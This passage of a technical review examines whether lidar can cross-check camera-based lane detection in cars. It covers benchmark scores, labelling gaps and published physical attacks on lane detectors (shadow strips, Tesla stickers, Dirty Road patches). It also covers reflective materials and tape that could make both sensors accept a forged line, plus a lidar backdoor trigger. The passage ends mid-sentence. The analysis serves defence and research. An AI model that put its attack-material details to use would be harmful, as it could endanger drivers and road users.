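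The gap between 82.1% and 26.4% probably makes thresholding look weaker than it is. Certad and colleagues' threshold program scored 95.5% on data from the same model of lidar. They evaluated it only on points that the sensor had recorded, so a stretch of line without any points could not count as a miss. K-Lane's labels are continuous lines, and a program's score falls for every labelled cell it leaves empty, including cells behind a lorry. Certad and colleagues also set a new threshold for each laser, whereas K-Lane's rule-based program used preset values.

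The same network can score differently under different evaluation rules. Zhao, Heng and colleagues retested LLDN-GFC on about half of the original K-Lane test sweeps, matching whole lanes instead of cells, and obtained an F1 score of 77.2%. Their own network, LiLaDet, scored 79.4%. It finds lines in a bird's-eye view, then uses the three-dimensional points to correct the lines' positions.

The next table shows results on LiSV-3DLane for the road ahead of the car.

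| Method | Sensor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiLaDet | Lidar | 65.8% | 85.2% | 74.2% |
| LLDN-GFC | Lidar | 65.8% | 79.9% | 72.2% |
| Anchor3DLane, the best camera method | Camera | 57.2% | 33.4% | 42.2% |

About a third of LiLaDet's detections did not match a labelled lane. Some of these false detections were turn markings, which have similar intensity to lane lines. Turn markings are also made of paint and beads, so an intensity threshold could not separate them from lane lines, and a camera-based detector might make the same mistake.

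The test required each line's position in three dimensions, which lidar measures directly and a single camera has to estimate from a flat image. The camera methods' low scores therefore don't show that lidar is better at detecting paint. On K-Lane, one camera method had a precision of 82.4%, higher than LiLaDet's 72.8%, but found less than a third of the labelled lanes.

Pandar128 gives the best indication of how much results vary between roads. Beránek and colleagues tested their method, SimpleLidarLane, on six one-minute drives, each with at least one difficulty such as rain, roadworks or city streets. They counted a point on a line as correct if it was within 20 cm sideways of its true position. The F1 scores were 0.91, 0.91, 0.93, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.59. As the lowest score shows, a good average can hide a minute of driving in which lidar would be of little use as a check.

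The average in the paper's table is 0.85, but the text gives 80.95%. The text probably quotes the wrong column, since 80.95% matches the average of another column that scores the same lines on a grid of 5 cm cells.

SimpleLidarLane reportedly reconstructed lines reliably up to 40 m away in good conditions and 25 m in bad weather. Its map ends at 40 m, so its reach in good conditions could be greater. At 100 km/h, a car covers 25 m in 0.9 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a disagreement and respond.

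### Real lines that the labels leave out

All these scores measure agreement with the labels. To label K-Lane, Paek and colleagues projected each point cloud onto a flat map, kept the points above an intensity threshold and drew lines through them. A worn line that returned no more light than the asphalt would leave no points to draw through. If the labels omit that line, missing it does not lower a network's score.

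K-Lane's labelling tool showed a camera image alongside the lidar map, so annotators could have added some lines from the image. They evidently continued lines behind vehicles, because K-Lane counts the hidden lines in each sweep. Paek and colleagues don't report how often annotators labelled a line visible only in the camera image.

In *3D-LaneNet*, Garnett, Cohen and colleagues (2018) used lidar to label 85,000 images for training and testing a camera network. Their labels omit lines that the lidar did not record well enough because they were blocked or too far away, so they describe the labels as somewhat noisy.

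The other datasets have related weaknesses. Specialists marked the lines in LiSV-3DLane by hand, but a program then added more points by searching for high intensity near those marks. Pandar128's rules exclude lines that are hidden or not visible. People made Cheng and colleagues' test labels by marking images made from lidar intensity.

Missing labels could substantially inflate measured recall. If the labels omit one real line in ten and a network finds 85% of the labelled lines, it may be finding only about 77% of the real ones. Missing labels can also lower measured precision, because a correctly detected line counts as a false detection if it is unlabelled. This might explain part of LiLaDet's low precision.

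A fair test of the cross-check needs an independent record of where the paint is. Eckelmann and colleagues' Dresden test field had surveyed positions, but they reported lidar results only for retroreflective tape. Labels drawn from camera images taken in clear daylight would also provide such a record on ordinary roads, at least for lines a person can see.

### Lines that a network infers

Networks can also detect a line where the lidar recorded no paint. When Paek and colleagues examined a patch of road where a vehicle hid the line, they found that LLDN-GFC gave high weights to patches with visible lines and used them to predict the hidden line's position.

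Carneiro, Nascimento and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping Road Lanes Using Laser Remission and Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a self-driving car to handle Brazilian city streets where markings were poor or absent. They built intensity maps with 20 cm cells and labelled the lanes by hand, including doubtful boundaries, which they marked as 50% certain. They then trained a network to predict the lanes from the maps.

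The network classified 83.7% of cells correctly and sometimes found real lanes the labellers had left out. On a 3.7 km drive, the car performed as well with the network's lanes as with a path prepared by people.

This ability is useful for steering, but when lidar is used to cross-check a camera, agreement between the two may not be evidence of paint. If a road crew removes one line and leaves its neighbours, a camera might mistake the scar for a line, and a lidar network might infer a line in the same place from the remaining ones. The two outputs would then agree even though the lidar had measured only bare road there.

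A program could guard against this by checking the raw points after the network reports a line. It would compare the intensity of points on the line with that of points on either side, and record how many points there were. Certad and colleagues' program already does part of this by requiring a minimum number of points per line.

SimpleLidarLane falls between the two approaches. A U-Net marks cells that look like paint, then DBSCAN groups them and RANSAC fits the lines. Beránek and colleagues say that separate steps make it easier to find which one failed. Separate steps also make it possible to check which cells support a line, though the U-Net may have filled in some of those cells from context.

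### Dense intensity images and newer networks

Much of the newer work tries to fill the gaps in sparse lidar data. Gao and colleagues used a low-cost Livox sensor whose beams follow a different path in each scan, so scans taken while the sensor stands still gradually cover the whole scene. They combined 500 scans at each stop into a dense intensity image, then trained a network to produce the same image from a few scans. On a moving robot, the system combines five scans, which take half a second to collect, and the network fills in the rest of the image in about 50 milliseconds.

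The result looks like a black-and-white photograph, so software designed for cameras can use it. Gao and colleagues further trained LaneATT, a camera lane detector, on 1,300 of these images. On 200 test images from three places with different lighting, its accuracy (the share of lane points it placed close enough to the true position) ranged from 93.3% to 96.1%. On average, about 6% of the lanes it reported were false, and it missed about 6% of the real ones.

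*Cyclops* (2026) trains the same detector on camera images, dense intensity images and lidar images with artificial colour. It reports 96.1% accuracy on dense intensity images in bright light and 93.3% in near darkness. These figures match the two ends of the range Gao and colleagues report, and the average error rates match too. The two papers probably report the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

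Filling in an image adds another stage of inference, because many pixels in the dense image are predicted from nearby measurements. The network learned from scenes in which lines usually continued, so it could bridge a real gap. It could also smooth away a faint line. A cross-check that used dense images would still need a record of which pixels the laser had measured.

In *LIE* (2026), a "teacher" network combines the point cloud with an intensity image during training, and a "student" network learns to reproduce the teacher's results from the sparse point cloud alone. Only the student runs in the car, which saves computing time. The student's points still include intensity, but it may also learn to predict lane features that those points barely show.

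The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists worn paint, hidden markings, bad weather and differences between sensors among the remaining problems. Lidar makers use different reflectivity scales, so a network trained to recognize paint with an Ouster lidar may do badly on readings from a Hesai one unless its developers convert the scales or retrain it.

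## Camera attacks on lanes and what a lidar would record of them

Researchers have misled lane-finding cameras with strips of sunlight, narrow stickers and large printed patches. They designed these marks only to fool cameras. Nobody appears to have published a lidar scan of one, so any account of what lidar would record has to start from each mark's material, size and position.

A mark that fools the camera might leave no trace in the lidar data, appear as an area of unusual brightness that isn't shaped like a line, or appear as a line, which would support the camera's error. If the genuine lines stay uncovered and lidar records them, the two sensors place the lane in different positions. That disagreement is better evidence of a problem than lidar failing to find a line that the camera detects.

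### Strips of sunlight

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes how an attacker can fool a lane detector without putting anything on the road. The attacker sets up a canopy with two long slits on private land beside the road. The canopy shades the lane except for two bright strips, which the detector can mistake for painted lines.

The researchers first brightened strips digitally in road images and searched for shapes that fooled three lane-detection networks at once. Strips longer than 10 m, about as wide as real lines and within 15° of the lane's direction worked consistently. They then used a driving simulator to test OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to many cars. The car failed to complete a left turn, drifted into oncoming traffic or ran off the road. With strips 35 m long, the average success rate was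 93%, which corresponds to 14 of the 15 combinations of speed and situation. One strip was never enough, because the car soon went back to following the real lane or the kerb.

They also built the attack for less than $250 and drove a Honda Civic with OpenPilot through it. The software detected the genuine lines at first, then switched to one strip of sunlight and then to both, and the car hit cardboard barriers. The paper describes only one such sequence and gives no success rate. The genuine lines were 1.6 m apart, narrower than the car, and both slits were in a canopy 1.2 m wide, so the false lane was narrower still. The test shows that OpenPilot can follow strips of sunlight instead of the real lines beside them, but it is weaker evidence that this would happen in a lane of normal width.

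A lidar should record no trace of the strips, because sunlight doesn't change how much of a laser pulse the asphalt reflects. Strong sun can make the readings noisier, but that would not produce a bright line. The exception is the ambient channel on sensors such as Ouster's, which would show the strips much as a camera does.

The genuine lines stay uncovered, so lidar could still record them, and its data could conflict with the camera's. The attack also needs sunshine, which usually means a dry road, where lidar detects beaded lines best. Of the attacks considered here, this is the one the cross-check is most likely to detect, as long as the genuine lines still have their beads.

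### Narrow white stickers

In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab attacked a real Tesla with small white stickers. According to Sato and colleagues, the attack made Autopilot follow false lines on a stretch of road without lane lines. In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues, several of them from Keen Lab, searched systematically for such attacks.

The researchers reverse-engineered the software of a Tesla Model S until they could change the camera image entering its lane detector and read the lane image it produced. A search program then varied the length, width, position and brightness of a mark, and scored each version by dividing the strength of the false lane by the visibility of the mark. In five scenes where the software had detected no lane on the relevant side, the highest-scoring marks were 1 to 5 cm wide and 59 to 133 cm long.

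The team then put white stickers on the ground and drove towards them, recording 60 frames between 15 m and 3 m away. One arrangement was a single sticker 1.5 m long and 1 cm wide, and another was two 40 cm stickers with a 70 cm gap between them. The detector reported a false lane over much of that distance, in bright and dark conditions, and responded most strongly to stickers that ran straight ahead.

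In the final test, the car crossed a junction in auto-steer mode at about 40 km/h and followed the stickers 5.1 m sideways into the oncoming lane. This was one filmed demonstration, again without a success rate. Jing and colleagues report that the swerve took 0.918 seconds and conclude that a driver could not have reacted in time. The reported time must be too short, because moving that far so quickly would require more than 1 g of sideways acceleration, which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres.

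A lidar would probably miss the stickers because they are so small. The sensor in the earlier calculation of scan-line gaps has 64 beams and is mounted 1.8 m above the road. At 12 m, its laser spot is about 1.8 cm wide, so a 1 cm sticker fills little more than half of it. Neighbouring points are nearly 4 cm apart, and only about one scan line crosses a sticker 1.5 m long. At 5 m, about six scan lines cross it, each giving roughly one point. Certad and colleagues' program discards any candidate with ten points or fewer, so it would not report a line.

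There were no lines across the junction for the lidar to record, so it would detect nothing while the camera detected a line. The same disagreement occurs when a genuine line has worn out, so it doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

### How bright is plain white tape?

A wider sticker would give the lidar more points, and its brightness would then matter. Plain white tape has no beads, so it reflects diffusely and stands out more on a darker road. *Cool Pavements* (2024) gives the albedo of asphalt, the share of sunlight it reflects, as about 0.05 when new and up to 0.15 after ageing. Albedo is only a rough guide to reflectance at a single laser wavelength, because it covers the whole solar spectrum, nearly half of which is near-infrared.

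Hesai gives the reflectivity of white cardboard as 90%. If white tape reflects as much, it would be 6 to 18 times as bright as the asphalt and would appear as an obvious line. Its contrast would be 5 to 17 on the measure that Biermeier and colleagues used on the German motorway, where the best flat marking reached 6.69.

The two worn white lines on that motorway suggest a much lower figure, since their lidar contrast was below 0.2. New vinyl tape is smoother than old paint, so it may reflect even more of a shallow beam away from the sensor. Asphalt also becomes mirror-like at grazing angles, according to *Cool Pavements*, though its reflection is mainly diffuse when light arrives from nearly overhead. The contrast of plain tape could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to well above that of a good beaded line. Direct measurements are scarce. In a laser test in *Assessing the Robustness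 of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (2023), a white material reflected more than a black one, but still fairly little.

If wide white tape shows up as a line in the lidar data, it would be the most dangerous of these marks for the cross-check, but it is fairly poor at fooling a camera where real lines are present. Sato and colleagues tested this by adding solid white lines, 10 cm wide, to video of marked roads and trying every angle and position within a set area. The table compares the best of these lines with their own attack, a printed patch, in an area of the same size.

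| Length of road altered | Drawn white line | Dirty Road patch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 2.5% | 66% |
| 18 m | 14% | 83% |
| 24 m | 31% | 91% |
| 36 m | 54% | 100% |

The drawn line left the genuine lines uncovered, and OpenPilot mostly continued to follow them. A lidar could also have recorded the genuine lines, so even if it had detected the tape, the tape would have added a line rather than replaced one. Unmarked roads and junctions don't offer this protection.

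### What was real in the Dirty Road tests

The Dirty Road attack uses an adhesive patch printed with a pattern that looks like dust and stains. Sato and colleagues generated the pattern by simulating how the car would move as it approached the patch. At each step they updated the camera image, then adjusted the pattern to bend the predicted path further to one side. In the main tests the patch was 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long. It had an asphalt-coloured base with pale grey marks on up to half of it, and the marks had to be darker than the lane lines.

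The attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the time an average driver needs to react to a hazard. The patches took about 0.9 seconds on average to push the car out. A lidar that turns ten times a second completes about nine sweeps in that time.

The researchers checked each stage of the attack separately:

| Test | Real | Simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Camera video from 40 short clips | Patch and the car's response | Success in 97.5–100% of 80 scenarios |
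| 1:12 scale model | Paper road, paper patch, camera and lighting | Nothing moved, so there was no driving | Steering command of 24.5° left, against 0.9° right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | OpenPilot software | Car, road and patch | Hit a barrier or lorry from all 18 starting positions |
| Toyota Camry | Car, road and cardboard boxes | Output of the lane detector | Hit the boxes in 10 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 without the attack |

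In the simulator, the patch was 70 m long, and the team ran each starting position ten times on a highway and ten times on a local road. In the Camry test, the team fed the car a recording of the false lane data from the simulated attack, with no patch on the road. The test therefore shows what the car does after its lane detector has failed, but provides no evidence that a printed patch would make the detector fail on that road.

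The only physical patch was printed on paper with an office laser printer. It represented a patch 4.8 m wide and 12 m long, and the steering command stayed between 20° and 24° to the left under twelve light levels. This is good evidence that the pattern still works against a camera when printed and under different lighting. But no car drove over a full-size patch, and nobody had to choose the ink and backing for one, which strongly affect what a lidar records.

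### The patch hides the genuine lines

The patch used by Sato and colleagues is 5.4 m wide, so it covers both lines of a standard 3.6 m lane. To make it look like an ordinary road repair, they printed copies of the covered lines on it in their original positions. A camera therefore records continuous lane lines, but the glass beads of the original lines are under the patch, and the lidar measures only the print.

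In the tests on recorded drives, the patch began 7 m ahead of the car. At 36 m long, it would end 43 m ahead, beyond the 40 m limit of SimpleLidarLane's map. The lidar might therefore have almost no genuine line within reach for most of the attack. Any lidar evidence against the camera would have to come from a missing line, or perhaps from the printed copies. If the copies return enough light, the lidar would record the true lane while the camera is being misled about it.

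An attacker could work faster by covering less of the road. Sato, Shen and colleagues, in *WIP* (2021), divided the area into fifteen pieces, each 1.8 m by 7.2 m, that one or two people could lay in 5 to 10 seconds. In their digital tests, attacks with eight pieces succeeded in 93.8% of cases and attacks with six in 76.3%.

The fifteen pieces fit the area as a grid three wide and five long, with the lane lines under the outer columns. The middle column holds only five pieces, so at least three of the eight must cover a genuine line. If both lines are solid, between 14 m and 50 m of the 72 m of line would stay exposed, depending on the arrangement. A lidar would then record stretches of beaded line that could be compared with the camera's curve, so the quicker version of the attack should be easier to catch.

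### Grey ink in infrared light

Printers can make the same grey in two ways. One uses black ink, which usually contains carbon and absorbs both visible and near-infrared light. The other mixes cyan, magenta and yellow inks, which together absorb visible light but let most near-infrared light through to the surface underneath.

Suppose asphalt reflects 10% of a lidar's light and the patch is printed on white vinyl that reflects 80%. With carbon ink that reflects 4%, dots covering about 92% of the vinyl would match the asphalt to both the eye and the laser. With the three coloured inks, the patch could look identical to a driver but reflect close to 80% of the laser light, so the lidar would record a rectangle up to eight times as bright as the road. Printers often combine both methods, so the result would depend on the printer's settings and probably lie in between.

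How the printed lane lines appear to the lidar also depends on the ink. On a carbon-grey patch, they would be bare white vinyl on a dark background and might show up as a faint line in the correct place. On a patch printed in coloured inks, they would blend into the bright rectangle, along with the dirt pattern. If the pattern were printed in white ink on a dark backing, both the lines and the dirt would be bright.

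Black materials that look alike can reflect different amounts of infrared light. In *Characterization of the Reflectivity of Various Black Materials*, Marshall, Williams and colleagues (2014) measured tapes, paints, paper and fabrics between 250 and 2,500 nm, a range that includes both common lidar wavelengths. They were looking for materials that would stop stray light inside a telescope's instruments. Black construction paper was unsuitable beyond 600 nm, and black permanent marker was unsuitable for everything except very blue light. Most of the purpose-made blackout materials stayed dark across the whole range. An attacker who used an ordinary black material to hide a genuine line could therefore leave a mark that appears pale in the lidar's intensity data.

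*Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) describes a small experiment that compared two lidars on eight colours of the same paper. The reported intensity varied with colour. The coloured paper was only about 2.4 m away, so the readings are little help in predicting the return from a sheet lying flat on the road 20 m ahead.

Texture adds more doubt because a smooth patch, like smooth tape, might appear darker than the rough asphalt around it even if it is pale in infrared. On a map of the raw points, a rectangle wider than the lane would be easy to tell from a painted line, whether it was brighter or darker than the asphalt.

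Lane-finding software might not handle it as well. Certad and colleagues' program, which searches repeatedly for straight strips of bright points, could find several false lines inside a large bright rectangle. Checking that the road is darker on either side of each line would remove most of them. The dirt pattern seems unlikely to produce a line, because its blotches are irregular and the scan lines sample only narrow slices of it, but a neural network might still join some of the blotches into one.

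### Expected record for each mark

The table separates the evidence about the camera from the evidence about lidar. "Measured" means that a physical mark misled a real camera system.

| Mark | Effect on camera | Expected lidar record | Genuine lines | Basis for lidar record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips of sunlight | Measured, on a car | No trace | Exposed | Inferred, with high confidence |
| Stickers 1 cm wide | Measured, on a car | No trace, or a few points | Absent at the junction | Inferred from beam size |
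| White line 10 cm wide, without beads | Simulated | Line, possibly very faint | Exposed | Inferred; contrast very uncertain |
| Dirty Road patch, carbon grey | Measured in miniature; otherwise simulated | Little or no trace, perhaps with faint copies of the true lines | Mostly covered | Inferred; no full-size patch exists |
| Dirty Road patch, coloured-ink grey on white | Simulated | Large bright area, not a line | Mostly covered | Inferred; no full-size patch exists |

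Every entry in the last column is an inference, because none of the Keen Lab, Dirty Road and shadow studies scanned its marks with lidar. All three attacked systems that find lanes with a camera. Sato and colleagues suggest lidar as a possible defence but did not test it, and the shadow study leaves sensor fusion to future work. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the sensors and perception software of self-driving vehicles, and found that most of these also concerned only one type of sensor. Their own simulated attack on a camera and lidar together created false objects, not false lanes.

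The claim that a camera attack leaves no matching line in lidar therefore rests on optics and on measurements of other materials. For sunlight, the optics leave little doubt. For tape and printed patches, the missing measurements would be fairly cheap to make. A team could lay samples of plain white tape and of vinyl printed in both kinds of grey on old and new asphalt, next to a beaded line, and scan them from 10 to 40 m away. The samples would not have to fool a camera, since the test would measure only how much laser light they return.

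## Reflective materials that could make lidar agree with a false line

The published lane attacks used marks chosen to fool cameras, and most of those marks would probably leave no line in lidar data. An attacker who knew about the cross-check could choose a different material. The false line would have to appear in the same place and with the same shape in both the camera and lidar data. In the lidar data, it would also need enough contrast with the road and enough points on successive scan lines for software to join them up.

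### A false line made of real marking tape

Commercial marking tape should meet these conditions because manufacturers design it to look like a line to drivers and to reflect light back to its source. A strip of tape is a single object, so the camera and lidar measure it in the same place without extra work by the person who laid it.

The software also has to allow for ordinary position errors, which makes the sensors more likely to appear to agree. The average errors in the Dresden trial suggest that the two sensors would typically place the same line about 1.2 m apart if their errors were independent. A check that tolerated this difference would treat two lines a third of a lane apart as the same line.

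New tape retroreflects more strongly than paint or thermoplastic, and it kept its lidar brightness for three years in Michigan, so a false line made from it would also have enough contrast. If the line were as long and wide as a genuine one, it would get just as many laser points. It should therefore pass a simple brightness check, such as the threshold that Certad and colleagues use, and it might stand out better than worn paint beside it.

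Nobody appears to have tested this with a deliberately false line. The nearest evidence is the bright temporary tape in West Lafayette.

If a camera and a lidar both detect a forged line of tape, they are correct that the road has a marking there. The line is false because the road authority did not put it there, and neither a camera image nor a laser return shows who laid a line.

A false line that passes the lidar cross-check might still fail to steer the car. Sato and colleagues drew white lines on video of marked roads, and those lines often failed to do so. The genuine lines would pass the cross-check too, so the software would still have to choose between them and the false one. It would be more likely to choose wrongly if the genuine lines were worn or missing.

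### The price of concealment

Even if tape can defeat lidar, adding lidar could make attacks harder. Against a camera alone, an attacker can use marks that people don't take for lane lines, such as dirt, very thin stickers or strips of sunlight. To mislead lidar as well, the attacker has to lay a bright line that every driver and road worker can see. The price of tape is a minor obstacle, since Indiana pays only about $19 a metre for white tape. Being visible is a bigger one, but a neat line of tape looks much like roadworks, and a report an hour later would not help the first car.

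An attacker who wanted to keep the disguise would need a patch that looked dull to people, misled the camera and returned laser light in the shape of a line. In the Dirty Road attack, the false lane exists only in the output of the camera's neural network and can shift from frame to frame as the car approaches. Because a reflective stripe doesn't move, the attacker would have to keep the camera's false curve aligned with the stripe for the whole approach, which no published attack has tried to do.

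Some materials look dark but reflect infrared light. Jeong, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual‐Function Ceramic Pigments for Energy‐Efficient and Secure Autonomous Vehicles*, developed pigments to keep cars cooler in the sun and make them easier for lidar to detect. Jekal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of LiDAR-Detectable True Black Core/Shell Nanomaterial and Its Practical Use*, made a black coating, also to help lidar detect cars. *Improvement of near-infrared (NIR) reflectivity and black color tone by doping Zn2+* compares a new pigment with black pigments already on sale. In the table, lightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white.

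| Material | Visible appearance | Near-infrared reflectance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary black pigment (Jeong and colleagues) | 5% reflectance | 4% |
| Black ceramic pigment (Jeong and colleagues) | 5% reflectance | 47% |
| Black nanoparticle coating (Jekal and colleagues) | Lightness 11.4, against 10.9 for black paint | 28% |
| Carbon black (third paper) | Lightness 2.7 | 12% |
| Three other black pigments on sale (third paper) | Lightness 24–26 | 40–52% |

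Jeong and colleagues also report that combining their pigments with ordinary ones can produce letters or patterns that are invisible to people but show up clearly in infrared images, at least on a small sample. They propose using such patterns to prevent counterfeiting.

None of this work involved roads. Jeong and colleagues' reflectance figures are averages over 750 to 2,500 nm, so the value at 905 nm could be higher or lower. Jekal and colleagues did use a lidar, but on pieces of glass 5 cm across. They ran the sensor in depth mode, which shows whether it can locate a sample but not how bright a stripe would look against asphalt. The sensor was also a short-range model. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists its maximum range as 9 m and its wavelength as 860 nm, not the 905 nm that Jekal and colleagues give.

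The beam's shallow angle is a bigger difficulty because these pigments reflect mainly diffusely. To a lidar 1.8 m above the road and 30 m away, a flat diffuse surface with 47% reflectance would appear to reflect about 3%, compared with about 94% for a beaded line that meets Indiana's minimum for thermoplastic. In theory, the pigment would still be almost five times as bright as asphalt with 10% reflectance at the same angle.

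In practice the stripe could be much fainter. The two worn white lines on the German motorway barely stood out in lidar, although their pigment should reflect at least as much infrared light as these dark pigments. Jeong and colleagues chose particle sizes that scatter extra light back towards the source, but they say the effect is not strictly retroreflection. No one appears to have published a demonstration of a flat road surface that looks dull to people and retroreflects a laser.

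### Retroreflective patches on traffic signs

The closest published attack with retroreflective material targets traffic signs. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) covered parts of signs with patches of the same colour. The patches were hard to notice by day, but at night they reflected the car's headlights and caused the camera software to misread the sign or miss it.

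On a five-point scale of unnaturalness, people rated patched signs 2.04, untouched signs 1.81, and signs with earlier kinds of patch at least 3.69. The attack succeeded at least 60% of the time against the sign recognition in two 2024 production cars, a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan E-Note.

The attack on a stop sign depended heavily on low light. Its success rate was 41.5% in fairly bright evening light (1,170 lux), 85.9% about 20 minutes before sunset (900 lux) and 100% ten minutes later. The attack on a speed limit sign worked in much brighter light, with over 90% success at up to 4,000 lux.

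A lidar might respond to such material at any hour, because the lidar supplies its own light. If the patches also retroreflect infrared, they could look ordinary to a driver at noon but bright in the lidar's returns. This is an inference, because the work tested cameras. The work also concerns upright signs, which headlights hit fairly squarely. Sign material is not designed for the very shallow angle at which a lidar beam meets the road, so good results on a sign are weak evidence about a patch lying on the road.

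Tsuruoka and colleagues also tested a defence that puts one polarising filter on the light source and another on the camera. It stopped at least 75% of attacks that used micro-prism patches, which return light with tiny prisms instead of beads. The same idea would be hard to apply to lane lines, because a filter that suppressed retroreflection from a false line would also suppress it from the genuine lines.

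### A reflective plate on a rear window

*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack on lidar in which the choice of material was central. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with training data so that a neural network learns to make a particular mistake whenever it encounters a chosen trigger. The trigger here was a small plate coated with titanium dioxide and disguised as a sticker on a car's rear window. It was meant to make the network misjudge the car's size or miss the car entirely.

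The researchers scored several materials, giving diffuse reflection four times the weight of mirror-like reflection because a mirror sends light back only from a narrow range of angles. Titanium dioxide scored best. They don't name retroreflectors among the candidates, and their reasons for choosing a diffuse material apply to an upright plate that other cars approach from many directions.

The reported success rate of 93.5% matches the average for four car detectors, three that used lidar alone and one that combined it with a camera. The aim was to shrink the box that a detector draws around a car, and the paper defines success as the proportion by which the box shrank, not the share of cars that disappeared. In a separate test of disappearance on one detector, the rate was 95.3%.

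Brightness mattered less than the choice of a reflective material suggests. On the detector that combined both sensors, a simulated trigger with realistic brightness scored 95.9%, and one with no brightness information still scored 81.6%. A rear window normally returns few laser points, so a plate there adds an unusually dense patch of them. A flat mark on a road adds hardly any points because the asphalt already returns them, so its effect would depend almost entirely on brightness.

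The two cases also differ in beam angle. *Automotive Lidar Modelling Approach Based on Material Properties and Lidar Capabilities* (Muckenhuber, Holzer and Bockaj, 2020) treats infrared reflectance as a property that changes with the angle of the beam. A white diffuse plate returns far more light when it faces the sensor than when it lies flat on the road. Titanium dioxide is also the usual white pigment in paint, so a line coated with it would be much like a painted line without beads.

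The attack also needs poisoned training data, so it could work against a neural network that finds lanes but not against a simple brightness threshold, which has no training data. Khan and colleagues list one backdoor attack on lane detection, which targeted a camera system and used traffic cones as the trigger. *Mirage* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on lidar object detectors that uses a reflective patch as the trigger. Its tests were entirely digital.

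### Objects that deceive both sensors

Researchers have deceived cameras and lidar at the same time, but with objects rather than lane lines. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used 3D-printed objects whose shapes made detection software overlook them. A lidar on a real vehicle missed one of these objects in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene, both sensors missed the object at 85–90% of the positions tested. In a driving simulator, a car hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a later attack that used one object against a camera, lidar and radar.

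These attacks work by changing an object's shape, and a lane line is almost flat. Cao and colleagues argue that stickers barely affect lidar because they change an object's colour but not its shape. This is fair for obstacle detection, which relies mostly on the positions of points, but lane detection relies on the brightness of the points, which a sticker made of the right material could change.

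Khan and Hasan (2026) come closest to forged agreement in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, where they tried to make a camera and lidar agree on an object that wasn't there. In 400 recorded road scenes, they added a picture of a car or pedestrian to the camera image and matching points to the lidar data. The detection software reported the false object in 85.5% of scenes (88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians).

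The simulation began with false data from both sensors. Khan and Hasan took the false objects from other scenes in the same dataset, so the software received much the same kind of data as it would from a real car. The result shows that software can accept consistent false data, but not that an attacker could produce such data on a road.

The proposed physical attack would need separate signals for the camera and lidar, aligned in space and to within tens of milliseconds while the car moves. A line of reflective tape needs no such alignment because both sensors detect the same object, so faking agreement between them is easier for a lane line than for a phantom car.

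There appears to be no published attack of this kind on lanes. The review by Khan and colleagues lists three attacks on lane detection, all against cameras, and none of its seven attacks on combined sensors concerns lanes. The survey by Guesmi and Shafique covers 19 physical attacks on lidar but deals with object detection. The gap may exist less because the attack is difficult than because laying a line of commercial tape is of little research interest.

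### Hiding genuine lines and disturbing the sensor

Hiding a genuine line removes evidence that could contradict the camera, but it doesn't make lidar agree with a false line. Any covering that blocks the beads can hide the line from lidar, including a Dirty Road patch or ordinary dirt. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists dark or absorptive materials among the causes of missing lidar returns. A hidden line can look the same as a worn one in the lidar data.

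Someone can also interfere with the lidar itself. In *You Can’t See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) used a laser to add false echoes that caused the system to discard genuine points. Against a car moving at 5 km/h, they removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%. One of the defences they proposed detected every attack in their tests with almost no false alarms. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) showed that mirrors can hide real objects from lidar or create phantom ones. The phantom objects made their test vehicle's driving software brake unnecessarily.

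Both studies were about obstacles. On a road surface, this kind of interference would probably leave a gap in the point cloud, whereas a worn line still returns points about as bright as asphalt. Software that distinguishes weak returns from missing ones could therefore detect some interference, although wet roads also cause gaps.

### Telling a forged line from roadworks

Road crews create a sharp contrast in brightness when they patch a tape line with paint, as they did on Interstate 74, so a line of tape that is much brighter than the lines around it could be either forged or genuine. Temporary tape also varies too much in brightness from place to place for any one level to identify roadworks.

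Lidar intensity is also little help in recognising the yellow tape that some countries use for temporary lines. In *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception*, black paper gave a lower intensity than white paper, but six other colours gave similar readings to one another.

Tape laid on top of the road also has raised edges. At 30 m from a sensor mounted 1.8 m up, a surface 3 mm higher than the road returns a pulse from about 5 cm closer, because the beam meets the road at a shallow angle. That is more than the 2 cm range accuracy Hesai gives for its sensor, but the difference may be hard to detect because the laser spot at that distance is nearly 2 m long and asphalt can easily be uneven by a few millimetres. A camera might pick out the edge at close range, though genuine temporary tape has the same edge. A raised edge would be better evidence of a false line on roads where permanent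 tape lies in grooves, but even there crews lay temporary tape on the surface.

A line's sudden appearance is also grounds for suspicion, but the car needs a record of the road to notice it. Sato and colleagues suggest comparing the lanes the camera detects with a detailed map, which they considered more practical in 2020 than fitting lidar to ordinary cars. They warn that such maps are expensive to maintain and that the comparison would raise false alarms when the car misjudges its position on the map or its lane detector makes an ordinary error. Roadworks would cause more false alarms because they often move the lanes.

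The surroundings may be more informative than the tape. Roadworks usually come with cones, signs and an entry in the road authority's records, so a new line with none of these deserves more suspicion than one that is only bright. Software could check for all three, but the records would have to be current, because the cones can already be gone the morning after a crew re-marks a road.

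## Combining camera and lidar evidence: independence, alarms and disagreement

A lidar result can make a camera's detection of a lane line more or less credible, but is rarely conclusive. Its value depends on how often lidar also detects a line when the camera is right and how often it does so when the camera is wrong.

### How much agreement is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of lidar agreement on the odds that a line in the camera's output is genuine:

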